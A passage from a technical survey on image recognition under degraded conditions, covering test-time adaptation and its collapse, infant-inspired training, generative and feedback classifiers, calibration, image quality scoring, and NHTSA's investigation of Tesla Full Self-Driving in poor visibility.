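With very few images, the new averages depend too much on the images' content. A picture of a snowfield, for example, has a high mean brightness even if nothing is wrong with the camera. Schneider and colleagues found that with no weight on the stored values (*W* = 0), adaptation needed about eight images to do better than no adaptation. Mixing in the stored values makes the method safer but weakens the correction. Tent has a further problem with single images, because the easiest way to reduce the entropy of one prediction is to give the most likely class a probability of 1, whether or not it is right. A batch makes this harder, because the same γ and β have to suit all its images.

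A large batch can also cause errors if it shows only one kind of object. In a batch of zebras, a filter that detects stripes has a high average output. Normalisation subtracts that average, which removes evidence that the animals are zebras. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. They took a network trained on the photographs, re-estimated its averages for batches of 64 images, and combined its predictions for each image and its mirror image. This worked well when the images arrived in mixed order, but when they arrived one class after another, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged network. A security camera that watches the same car park all night would produce a similar sequence.

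Mixed conditions cause the opposite problem, because one set of averages cannot suit them all. If a filter's mean output is 50 above the stored mean for half the images in a batch and 50 below it for the other half, the batch mean equals the stored mean, and neither shift is corrected. This could happen when a server receives pictures from different cameras, or when a car drives in and out of tunnels.

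### Collapse during long use

Errors can also build up over time. If an adapting network wrongly favours one class, reducing the entropy makes it more certain of that class and, because the weights are shared, more likely to assign other images to it too. Nothing in the objective prevents the network from giving every image the same label, since the entropy is at its lowest whenever the network is completely certain.

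Later methods try to learn only from reliable predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two of them, EATA and SAR. EATA ignores images whose predictions have entropy above a threshold. SAR does this too, and also steers the network towards weights that can change slightly without much effect on the entropy. DeYO and ReCAP are more recent methods of this kind.

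Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, tested these methods under difficult conditions, with one image at a time and the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 that normalises each image separately, so it stores no averages. For the first column of results, the network started each corruption with its original weights. For the other columns, it went through all 15 corruptions, or 750,000 images, without a planned reset. OriTTA is Hwang and colleagues' own method.

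| Method | Restart before each corruption | No restart, random order | No restart, one class after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| DeYO | 42.9% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 40.8% | about 42% |

Adaptation helped at first. After adapting to Gaussian noise, SAR correctly classified 41.2% of the images with shot noise, compared with 31.0% when it started afresh. After a few more corruptions, most of the methods had collapsed, and their accuracy often stayed close to zero for the rest of the sequence.

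Collapse also depends on chance. Hwang and colleagues repeated the test on fog alone 100 times, with the images in a different order each time. Accuracy fell below 5% in all 100 runs with Tent, 66 with DeYO, 33 with ReCAP, and none with EATA, SAR or OriTTA. A developer who tested ReCAP only once would probably miss a failure that occurs in a third of runs.

A simple remedy is to restore the network's original weights at fixed intervals, which is how Hwang and colleagues describe RDumb, a method Press and colleagues introduced in 2023. Resetting limits the damage, but it also discards useful adjustments, and a collapse can still last until the next reset.

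OriTTA restarts only when it detects a collapse. Before use, the software calculates an ideal position for each class among the features that the network's last layer receives, using that layer's weights and one artificial image per class but none of the original training data. When a test image's features are near the ideal position of its predicted class, the software adjusts the normalisation weights to move them closer. It ignores most other images. It also keeps one recent image for each predicted class and regularly classifies this collection again. A network that has not collapsed spreads these images over all the classes. If more than a quarter of them go to one class, the software restores the original weights.

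Hwang and colleagues compared OriTTA with six earlier methods, including the five in the table. It had the highest average accuracy in all 16 combinations of four networks, two image orders, and running with or without restarts. The size of its lead depended heavily on the network. With a vision transformer, no restarts and images in random order, OriTTA reached 62.9% and the next best method 61.6%. Much of the instability in the table is therefore specific to the ResNet. The tests switch abruptly from one software-generated corruption to the next, whereas real weather changes gradually and several degradations occur together.

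*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes longer tests that repeat the usual sequence of corruptions 20 times and add CCC, a long sequence that never repeats.

### Choosing when to adapt

Adaptation can help with one batch and harm the next, so a system could decide for each batch whether to use it. Zhang and colleagues developed a method called PORTAL that does this with a few labels. The unchanged network and several adapted versions classify the same batch. PORTAL then requests labels for some of the images they classify differently, since images they all classify the same way cannot show which version is better. It stops when more labels could not change the choice or when the likely benefit is too small to justify collecting them.

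When the PACS images arrived one class after another, PORTAL reached 51.3%, slightly above the unchanged network and far above constant adaptation, which reached 22.6%. PORTAL offered little benefit when adaptation already worked well. On CIFAR-10-C, it reached 79.3%, compared with 79.7% for always using new averages and mirror images.

A version of the method also worked on the full set of 750,000 ImageNet-C images at the highest severity. It chose between two versions of a network that was already adapting with the help of labels, and reduced the error from 50.1% to 49.6%, improving results for all 15 corruptions. This took about four labels per batch, in addition to those used in the trial updates. A factory inspector or a radiologist could supply labels at that rate, but a car driving into fog would have no one to provide them.

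## Methods taken from human vision: infant-like training, generative models and feedback

Augmentation, restoration and test-time adaptation all keep the ordinary classifier. Some researchers instead start from how people come to see well in poor conditions. Babies' eyesight is weak at first and improves over years, and researchers can train a network on images that improve in the same way. People may also check a first guess against the signals from their eyes. This idea has inspired classifiers that test each possible label against the image, and networks in which later layers send signals back to earlier ones.

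### A visual diet modelled on childhood

A newborn sees little fine detail, colour or faint contrast. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of children born with cataracts which suggest that this poor early vision is useful. Children whose first sight after early surgery was relatively sharp can tell faces apart by their local features but miss changes in how the features are arranged. They also recognise grey pictures markedly less well than coloured ones. However, they had also missed a period of normal sight, so the sharp start may not be the only cause.

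Lu and colleagues used decades of measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 to design a training schedule called the developmental visual diet. The software assigns an age to each pass through the training set and alters the images to match eyesight at that age.

To imitate poor acuity, it blurs them. For a picture *w* pixels wide, their formula for the standard deviation of the blur simplifies to

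σ = *w* / (750*x*)

where *x* is acuity as a fraction of normal adult sight. At one thirtieth of normal, roughly a newborn's acuity, a picture 224 pixels wide gets a blur of 9 pixels, which removes about 98% of the amplitude of stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. At a fifth of normal acuity, the blur is 1.5 pixels.

To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the software splits the picture into wave patterns and deletes the weak ones. It deletes every pattern whose power, as a share of the strongest pattern's, is below

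β(1 − *C*) / max(*t*/λ, 1)

where *t* is the age in months and *C* is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the starting threshold and how fast it falls. In one version β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. If *C* is close to 0 at birth, the software deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. At 225 months, with *C* at 0.9, the threshold would be 15 times lower. Blur removes patterns because they are fine, whereas this step removes them because they are faint, so a strong outline survives and a weak texture disappears.

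For colour, the software averages the picture with a grey copy and gives the coloured version more weight as the age rises.

Lu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The training simulated the development of children's vision at a different pace for each version. The table gives each version's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its shape bias.

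| Training | Months of childhood per pass | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 34% | 63.0% |
| Diet favouring accuracy | 4 | 70% | 65.0% |
| Balanced diet | 2 | 83% | 58.7% |
| Diet favouring shape | 1 | 90% | plotted only |

The mildest diet doubled the shape bias and slightly raised accuracy. Stronger diets brought the shape bias closer to the human level of about 96% but reduced accuracy, by 4.3 points in the balanced version. Lu and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and shape bias across the settings they tried. The balanced diet also raised the shape bias of eight other networks, including vision transformers.

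An earlier abstract, *Getting into Shape* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), gives the ordinary network a shape bias of 45% rather than 34%. The increase is large with either figure. The two figures may differ because the scores were averaged differently; the later paper takes the median over 16 object categories.

The cue-conflict test is disputed, but the diet also improved results on pictures in which the parts of a scene together form a larger shape. The shape-favouring version, trained on ImageNet, identified the shape in 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The accuracy-favouring version identified only 16.4%, about the same as CLIP. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with misleading textures reached 14.3%, although such training produces a high shape bias. A network can therefore score well on the cue-conflict test without being good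 at finding shapes in a scene.

Lu and colleagues then tested the balanced version on 16 corruptions at five severities. At high severities, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under losses of image quality such as pixelation and JPEG compression. As Gaussian blur increased, the balanced version's accuracy on objects and faces roughly followed that of 20 human participants. The ordinary network had also trained with random blur and brightness changes, so a little exposure to degraded images would not have been enough to produce these gains.

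On corrupted images, however, Lu and colleagues compared the infant-like training diet only with ordinary training and training against deliberate attacks, not with AugMix or an encoder trained on billions of web pictures. Their finding that a small network can outperform far larger ones comes from the tests of shape.

### Contrast, blur and the order of the images

Earlier work on infant-like training concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues trained networks on each part of the infant-like training alone and on every combination to find out which part matters.

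| Parts of the diet | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast also contributed most to robustness. Acuity and colour helped against motion blur, defocus and JPEG compression but did little against noise or bad weather. Lu and colleagues explain that strong coarse patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry little beyond uniform texture. Deleting the weak patterns therefore leaves the network mainly shape to learn from.

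Lu and colleagues mention that contrast sensitivity may be influential partly because the network trains on low-contrast pictures for longer. Acuity improves fastest in the first year of life, which lasts only six passes through the training set at two months per pass, whereas contrast sensitivity matures more slowly. An experiment that kept both degradations for equally long would show how much of the difference in their influence comes from contrast itself.

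Jang and Tong's experiment suggests that blur can help more when it continues throughout training. They mixed blurry and clear pictures the whole time instead of starting with blur and then removing it. Their networks became more sensitive to shape and more robust to several kinds of noise, against which the acuity part of the diet did little. These networks also predicted the brain's responses to objects better than networks trained only on clear pictures. According to *Getting into Shape*, the gains from fixed levels of blur still leave networks far below human performance.

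Lu and colleagues tested whether the order of the training pictures matters, or whether the method is just ordinary augmentation with a mixture of clear and blurry pictures. For comparison, they presented the same altered pictures in random order. The network trained in the natural order had a higher shape bias from the equivalent of about 20 months onwards, and it made more shape choices and fewer texture choices in the middle and later parts of training. The order therefore increases the use of shape, but this comparison did not test whether it improves accuracy on degraded images.

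### Infant-like training on video

Cai and colleagues tested how training order affects the recognition of corrupted images. They trained their networks without labels, since babies learn to see without anyone naming each object. The networks learned from short videos that circle around objects in ten categories. Over 30 passes, the pictures went from nearly grey to full colour and from blurred to sharp. Training also pulled together the networks' representations of neighbouring frames, because views a moment apart usually show the same thing. A simple classifier trained with labels then identified the object from the finished representation.

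Cai and colleagues report a corruption error for a ResNet trained with SimCLR, a standard method of learning without labels, and tested on altered frames from similar videos. Lower is better, and the scale differs from that of the usual ImageNet-C results.

| Training | Corruption error |
|---|---|
| Full colour throughout | 90.8% |
| Colour to grey | 94.1% |
| Colour levels in random order | 87.3% |
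| Grey to colour | 84.8% |
| Blurred to sharp | 86.9% |
| Neighbouring frames pulled together | 86.2% |
| Grey to colour, blurred to sharp, and neighbouring frames | 72.0% |

For colour, the natural order did 2.5 points better than a random order and 9.3 points better than the reverse order. The combination worked much better than any of its parts alone.

Cai and colleagues also used the method as a warm-up for standard training. The networks trained on infant-like pictures for the first 30% of their training and on ordinary ones for the rest, and the rule about neighbouring frames applied throughout. The roughly 35,000 training frames came from videos recorded by a camera on a young child's head. The next table gives the corruption error on altered ImageNet photographs from 15 classes. DINO is another method of learning without labels.

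| Method and network | Standard training | Warm-up in random order | Warm-up in natural order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, vision transformer | 77.0% | 80.2% | 71.5% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 71.3% | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| DINO, vision transformer | 70.2% | 77.5% | 70.3% |
| DINO, ResNet | 77.4% | 89.6% | 66.7% |

The natural order beat the random one in all four cases, by 7 to 23 points. With the random order, the infant-like pictures made results worse overall. This is stronger evidence that order matters than the shape-bias result, although AugMix shows that well-chosen alterations can also help in random order.

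The gain over standard training was less consistent. The DINO transformer gained nothing on these photographs, though all four networks improved by 4 to 11 points on corrupted frames from the child's own videos. Standard training also lacked the rule about neighbouring frames, so the staged pictures may not account for the whole gain.

The networks also did not consistently learn to recognise objects as children do. In Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, children identified objects from silhouettes about as well as from realistic pictures, and better than from blurred ones. In the study by Cai and colleagues, infant-like training raised the DINO transformer's accuracy on silhouettes from 51.1% to 62.2% but lowered the SimCLR ResNet's from 54.4% to 41.1%. Guessing among the three classes would give 33%.

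Infant-like training changes which images a network sees and in what order, but not how the trained network turns an image into a label. Most of it is therefore data augmentation, and only the effect of order suggests a different way of learning. It is also faster than training against deliberate attacks, which took 4.62 times as long in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

The infant-like, shape-favouring diet reached a shape bias of 90% with 1.5 million images, while ViT-22B reached 87% with about four billion. Neither study tests whether infant-like training also improves accuracy on degraded images more than a larger dataset would for the same amount of compute.

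### Classifiers that test every label

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image, *p*(*y* | *x*). A generative classifier starts from the other end. It uses a model that can produce images of a given class, and asks how probable this particular image would be if the label were "dog", then "cat", and so on. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*) / *p*(*x*)

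If all labels are equally common, the best answer is the label that makes the image most probable.

Older generative models were too weak to do this for photographs. Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, changed that. To train one, engineers add random noise to pictures and teach a network to predict the noise, given a description of what the picture shows. The right description should make the noise easier to predict. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use this to classify an image without further training:

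1. The software chooses a noise level and a random noise pattern ε, and adds the noise to the image.
2. For each label *y*, the model predicts the noise from the noisy image and the label.
3. The software records the squared difference between the prediction and ε.
4. It repeats these steps with other noise levels and patterns, averages the errors for each label, and chooses the label with the lowest average.

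If *E*(*y*) is the average error for label *y*, the estimated probability of that label is

exp(−*E*(*y*)) / (sum of exp(−*E*) over all labels)

The error varies far more between noise patterns than between labels. Suppose the image shows a Great Pyrenees dog. With one noise pattern, the error might be 0.210 for the right breed and 0.214 for "Samoyed", and with another pattern 0.305 and 0.309. The error for the right breed is 0.004 lower both times. If the software tried the right breed with the second pattern and "Samoyed" with the first, the error for "Samoyed" would be 0.091 lower, only because of the noise. Li and colleagues therefore use the same noise for every label, which makes the comparison much more precise.

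With Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, the method correctly classified 61.4% of a sample of ImageNet photographs. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 scored 58.2%, and a larger CLIP-like model scored 76.8%. These models learned from different data, so Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. The table compares it with the most accurate of seven ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs.

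| Test | Diffusion model | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen for difficulty) | 30.2% | 20.8% |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and angles) | 33.9% | 39.9% |

The diffusion model did better only on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may put ordinary classifiers at a disadvantage, because such classifiers tend to make similar mistakes. None of these tests measures the effect of degradation.

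### Generative classifiers on distorted images

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested generative models on the 17 sets of altered images from the 2021 comparison of people and networks. They classified the images with Stable Diffusion and two Google models, Imagen and Parti. Imagen is a diffusion model, while Parti builds a picture piece by piece and can calculate the probability of an image directly.

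| Model | Accuracy | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 71% | 99% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 69% | 93% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 58% | 92% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 phrasings of each label | 71% | 57% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one phrasing | 55% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 80% | 87% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 21% | 0.21 |

Jaini and colleagues say that Imagen and Stable Diffusion were close to people in accuracy. Imagen reached this accuracy with pictures reduced to 64×64 pixels and one phrasing of each label. Its mistakes resembled people's more than any other tested model's did, but people's mistakes resembled one another's much more.

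All three generative models were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they had difficulty drawing a rotated or upside-down dog on request. A generative classifier can hardly recognise images to which its model assigns a low probability under every label. Imagen also did poorly on pictures that retained only fine detail. Jaini and colleagues attribute this partly to their scoring method, which gives more weight to some noise levels than to others.

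ViT-22B, which uses an ordinary classification method, was more accurate than Imagen on distorted images. Three versions, fine-tuned at different image resolutions, scored 84%, 80% and 64%. The best version had an error consistency of 0.20, and its errors were less human-like than Imagen's.

The noise may matter more than the generative method, because it hides fine texture. To test this, Jaini and colleagues added diffusion-style noise to the training images of an ordinary ResNet-50. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images, so much of the shape bias of generative classifiers can come from a form of augmentation.

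The same experiment shows that a stronger shape bias does not guarantee robustness. With noise in training only, accuracy on the distorted images rose only from 56% to 57%. With noise in both training and testing, it fell to 43%. Imagen's much higher accuracy must have other causes, such as its training on 860 million images, its text encoder or the generative method itself. The models differ in all these respects, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

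### Generative models and shortcuts

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) made a more controlled comparison by training all models from scratch on the same data. Their tests use misleading cues instead of degraded images. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds in the training set appear against water, and the hardest test pictures show them on land. The table gives accuracy on the group of examples that each method handles worst or, for tissue slides, on images from a new hospital. CivilComments uses text instead of images.

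| Test | Ordinary training | Best method against shortcuts | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The training objectives explain the difference. Once an ordinary classifier can label most pictures correctly from the background, its error on them is almost zero, so further training on them teaches it little about the bird. A generative model is trained to model the whole picture, so it must learn about both the bird and the background. Li, Kumar and Pathak found support for this in the text test, where the training signal from examples that fit the shortcut quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier but stayed steady in the generative one.

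Model size does not seem to explain the result. The image generator had 395 million weights and the standard ResNet-50 had 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. In another version of the text test, both methods used the same architecture, and the generative one was still more accurate on the worst group (61.4% against 35.7%), though less accurate on average (79.8% against 91.4%).

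It is uncertain whether this advantage extends to degraded images. Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied a simple mathematical model in which each example has one reliable feature, one shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. The reliable feature equals −1 or +1, depending on the class, plus random variation. When this variation had a standard deviation of 0.15, the generative method made almost no use of the shortcut after 16 training examples, whereas the ordinary method needed thousands. At 0.6, the reliable feature points to the wrong class about 5% of the time, and the generative method did worse than the ordinary one both on average and on the worst group.

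Noise and blur similarly make an object's reliable features more variable, so the advantage could shrink on badly degraded images. However, the model is far simpler than a photograph, and the researchers did not apply it to image quality.

### The cost of testing every label

Generative classification changes the computation itself, because the system compares each possible label with the image before choosing one, which makes it slow. The diffusion model trained on ImageNet tested each of 1,000 labels 250 times, so it needed 250,000 passes through the network to classify one photograph, compared with one pass for an ordinary classifier.

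Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues saved time by dropping unlikely labels early. For photographs of pets, they tried every breed 25 times, kept the best five and tried those another 225 times. This took 18 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card. An ImageNet photograph still took about 1,000 seconds with Stable Diffusion, so classifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than a year and a half. Jaini and colleagues say their approach "does not yield a practical classifier", and in 2025 Li, Kumar and Pathak wrote that running such classifiers still took an impractical amount of computation.

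For the same amount of computation, the evidence favours scaling up a model over using a generative classifier. ViT-22B was more accurate on the distorted images and needed only one pass. A generative model a tenth of its size would use as much computation after about ten passes, and a diffusion classifier needs many passes for every label. Lower resolution, parallel processing and better hardware would narrow the difference but not remove it.

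A more promising system uses an ordinary network to discard the labels that are clearly wrong, so that the diffusion model has to compare only a few. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that this saves time and raises accuracy.

### Evidence that people use feedback

Making a quick guess and then checking it more slowly resembles how the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described human vision in 1867. He argued that the brain may have to infer the likely causes of sensory input, which requires some model of how the world produces images. Jaini and colleagues note that the brain appears to be both fast, like an ordinary classifier, and robust, and that how it combines the two is still unknown.

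Feedback is one possible answer. In the brain, signals travel from the early visual areas to later ones, but also back again and among cells within each area. Neuroscientists call this recurrent processing. If people need it to recognise difficult images, they should take longer with those images than with easy ones, and interrupting the processing should impair recognition more.

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2018), Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues found that people could recognise objects even when less than 15% of the object was visible. People did much worse when a second pattern quickly followed the picture and interrupted processing. Recordings from inside the human brain showed later responses to partly hidden objects than to whole ones. Feed-forward networks recognised partly hidden objects poorly, and adding recurrent connections to a network restored much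 of its performance.

In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution of core object recognition behavior*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for the delay in monkeys. They compared images that both primates and feed-forward networks recognised with images that only primates recognised. In a late area of the monkeys' visual system, activity that identified the object appeared about 30 milliseconds later for the images that the networks failed to recognise.

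These experiments are good evidence that recurrent processing helps primates with hard images, but they do not show that an artificial network needs it. Engineers can "unroll" a fixed number of feedback rounds into a deeper feed-forward network that repeats the same weights, so a large enough network may achieve the same result without loops. The brain may reuse its cells because it has to fit inside a skull.

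In the 2021 comparison, people beat the best networks on blurred images and silhouettes even though a noise pattern cut their processing short after 200 milliseconds. A delay of 30 milliseconds fits within that time, so some feedback could have contributed, but prolonged checking could not.

### Networks with feedback

*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) describes CNN-F, a convolutional network that uses feedback to check its own labels. A second set of connections runs backwards and estimates what the earlier layers should contain if the current label is right. The network alternates between updating the label and updating these estimates until they agree. CNN-F was considerably more resistant to deliberate attacks than an ordinary network, but that is little evidence of how well it handles fog or sensor noise.

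*Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) adds feedback to an existing network and also tests it on ordinary corruptions. Each layer learns to predict the activity of the layer below it. The network processes an image in several rounds. In each round, a layer's new activity combines the signal from below, the prediction from above, its own previous activity, and a correction that reduces its error in predicting the layer below. Suppose that noise raises a signal from 6 to 10, while the layer above predicts 6. With weights of 0.5 for the signal, 0.3 for the prediction and 0.2 for a previous activity of 10, the new value before the correction is 8.8, so the prediction has moved the noisy value part of the way back to 6.

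Learning the predictions requires images but no labels. Choksi and colleagues report that feedback made two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, more robust to various corruptions. Both are small feed-forward networks by current standards, so the benefit may not carry over to encoders trained on billions of varied images.

Feedback can also come from a separate generative model. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite a 2023 system by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which an ordinary classifier proposes labels and a diffusion model tests them against the image. The system then uses the diffusion model's error to adjust the classifier. This adjustment improved accuracy on several artificial corruptions. Tent makes a network more certain whether or not it is right, whereas in this system a confident mistake can produce a large error and lead to a correction.

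CNN-F and Predify change the computation, which makes feedback a clearer conceptual advance than infant-like training. The practical case for feedback is weaker because every round takes extra time. Ten rounds through all the layers take roughly as much computation as one pass through a network ten times as deep, and the deeper network may gain just as much accuracy. To show that feedback itself helps, a study would have to give the feedback network and the deeper network the same training images and the same number of operations per image, then compare them on degradations neither had seen.

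## Detecting that the camera cannot see, and adding other sensors

Better training, repair and feedback all aim to get the right answer from a poor image. When the image lacks the information needed to answer, a system is safer if it withholds its answer and takes another photograph, slows a car or asks a person. It can do this only if it can tell that the image is too poor, which is a separate task from recognising what the image shows.

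### Confidence, calibration and refusal

Most classifiers assign a probability to every label, and the highest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure this by sorting the answers into groups with similar confidence:

expected calibration error = sum over the groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

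Suppose half the answers average 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other half average 70% confidence and 50% accuracy. The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20, or 12.5 percentage points. Developers can reduce it after training by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant chosen using labelled images. The constant suits only images like those, so calibration on clear photographs may not hold for degraded ones.

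The two-class model of Turgeman and Tirer shows how a calibrated classifier can become overconfident. The average images are −μ and +μ, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. For an image *x*, the best classifier calculates

log-odds of the second class = 2μ·*x* / σ²

where μ·*x* multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results. In the earlier example with *S* = 4, the classifier is right 97.7% of the time and its average confidence is also 97.7%.

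If the light falls to a quarter and photon noise is the only noise, μ and σ² both shrink to a quarter. Their ratio stays the same, so the old formula still gives the right log-odds. Accuracy and average confidence both fall to 84.1%. But cameras usually brighten dark pictures. If the software multiplies every pixel by four, the difference between the classes returns to its original size, while the noise is twice its original strength. Accuracy remains 84.1%, but the old formula now gives an average confidence of 95.8%, because brightening has removed the sign that the image was dark.

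This matters when a system uses its confidence to decide whether to answer. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong answer < cost of refusing

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a refusal, the system should answer only when *p* is above 95%. The table applies this rule to the brightened images.

| How the classifier calculates confidence | Images answered | Errors among the answers |
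|---|---|---|
| With the original noise level | 82% | 10.4% |
| With the actual noise level | 33% | 2.1% |

The miscalibrated system answers far too often and makes five times as many errors per answer.

Large models can also be confident and wrong. The averages from BENCH-C imply that when corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the models gave the wrong option an average probability of at least 0.68. But in *Know When to Zoom*, two Gemini models were confidently wrong about missed details far more often than two Claude models were, so overconfidence is not inevitable in neural networks.

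Confidence scores are less useful for detecting objects than for naming them. If a detector finds no car in the fog, it gives no confidence score for a car. Detection software therefore also needs a way to estimate whether it could have detected a car if one were there.

### Checking the quality of face photographs

One solution is to score the image itself, either by measuring its sharpness, contrast and exposure or by using a network trained to predict recognition errors from the image alone. Peak signal-to-noise ratio is unsuitable because it requires a clean original for comparison. The score should reflect how likely the recogniser is to make errors, which may differ from how bad the image looks to a person. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, for example, vision-language models lost little accuracy on very dark pictures and much more on slightly scrambled ones.

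Face recognition is the best-developed example. A passport office can check a photograph while the applicant is still present and take another if necessary. OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), software from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives an overall score and separate scores for properties such as sharpness, lighting and head position. The overall score helps the passport office decide whether to accept the photograph, and the separate scores help the operator correct it.

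The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software from many developers that scores the quality of photographs. One way to test the scores is to discard the photographs with the lowest ones and see how far recognition errors fall. Suppose a recogniser fails to match 200 of 10,000 pairs of photographs of the same person, an error rate of 2%. If the 500 pairs with the lowest scores include 150 of the failures, discarding them leaves 50 failures in 9,500 pairs, or 0.5%. Discarding 500 pairs at random would leave the rate at about 2%.

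Road scenes are harder to score than face photographs, which show a known subject in a known position. A low-contrast road image might show thick fog or just an empty road under a grey sky. Glare may also hide a pedestrian but leave the rest of the image clear, so an average over the whole image can miss the glare. Even if the system detects a poor image, a moving car cannot wait for a better one.

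### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, calls a degradation detection system. This software is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver.

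NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers about 2.4 million vehicles and describes the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It had identified nine incidents, with one death and one injury, and planned to examine six more. It also defined the problem more narrowly, as a failure to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no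 alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

If a car is travelling at 108 kilometres per hour (30 metres per second), the software must warn the driver more than 100 metres before a stationary obstacle for the car to stop in time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking, and the car needs another 64 metres to stop at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

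Tesla began developing an improved detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned that the updated detector still fails to recognise glare and airborne particles or to warn drivers properly. In March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes that some may have gone unreported.

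Making the detector more sensitive produces more false alarms, which can far outnumber the justified ones because dangerous conditions are rare. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 100 out of 100,000 minutes of driving, and a detector gives an alarm in 90% of those minutes but also in 1% of the others. It will produce 90 justified alarms and 999 false ones. Drivers may learn to ignore such a system, and a car that brakes at every alarm could cause crashes.

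NHTSA is investigating how Tesla handled this trade-off. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, the agency asks for the detector's thresholds, its counts of missed and false alarms, and the number of training and test images that contain fog, glare or dust. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and how much time passed between an obstruction first appearing, its detection, the alert and the handover to the driver. NHTSA suspects that some drivers did not know that FSD could no longer see properly or that they had to intervene.

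The letter also includes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they imply that FSD can do more than it can. In one, Tesla says that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks NHTSA to keep marked parts of the company's first answers secret permanently, including its analysis of how well FSD works, because competitors could benefit from them. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore cannot check how Tesla arrived at the figure of three of nine.

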